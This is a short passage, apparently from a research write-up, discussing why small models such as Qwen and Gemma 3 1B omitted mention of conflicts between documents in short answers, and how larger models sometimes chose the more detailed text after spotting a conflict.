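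Qwen ran with its thinking mode off, and Gemma 3 1B has no such mode, so these failures are omissions from short answers, not unfaithful reasoning traces. If the prompt required a comparison, the model would probably mention the conflict more often, since it would have to discuss both documents. It might still give a poor reason for its choice, as larger models did when they identified a conflict and then chose the text that was more detailed.
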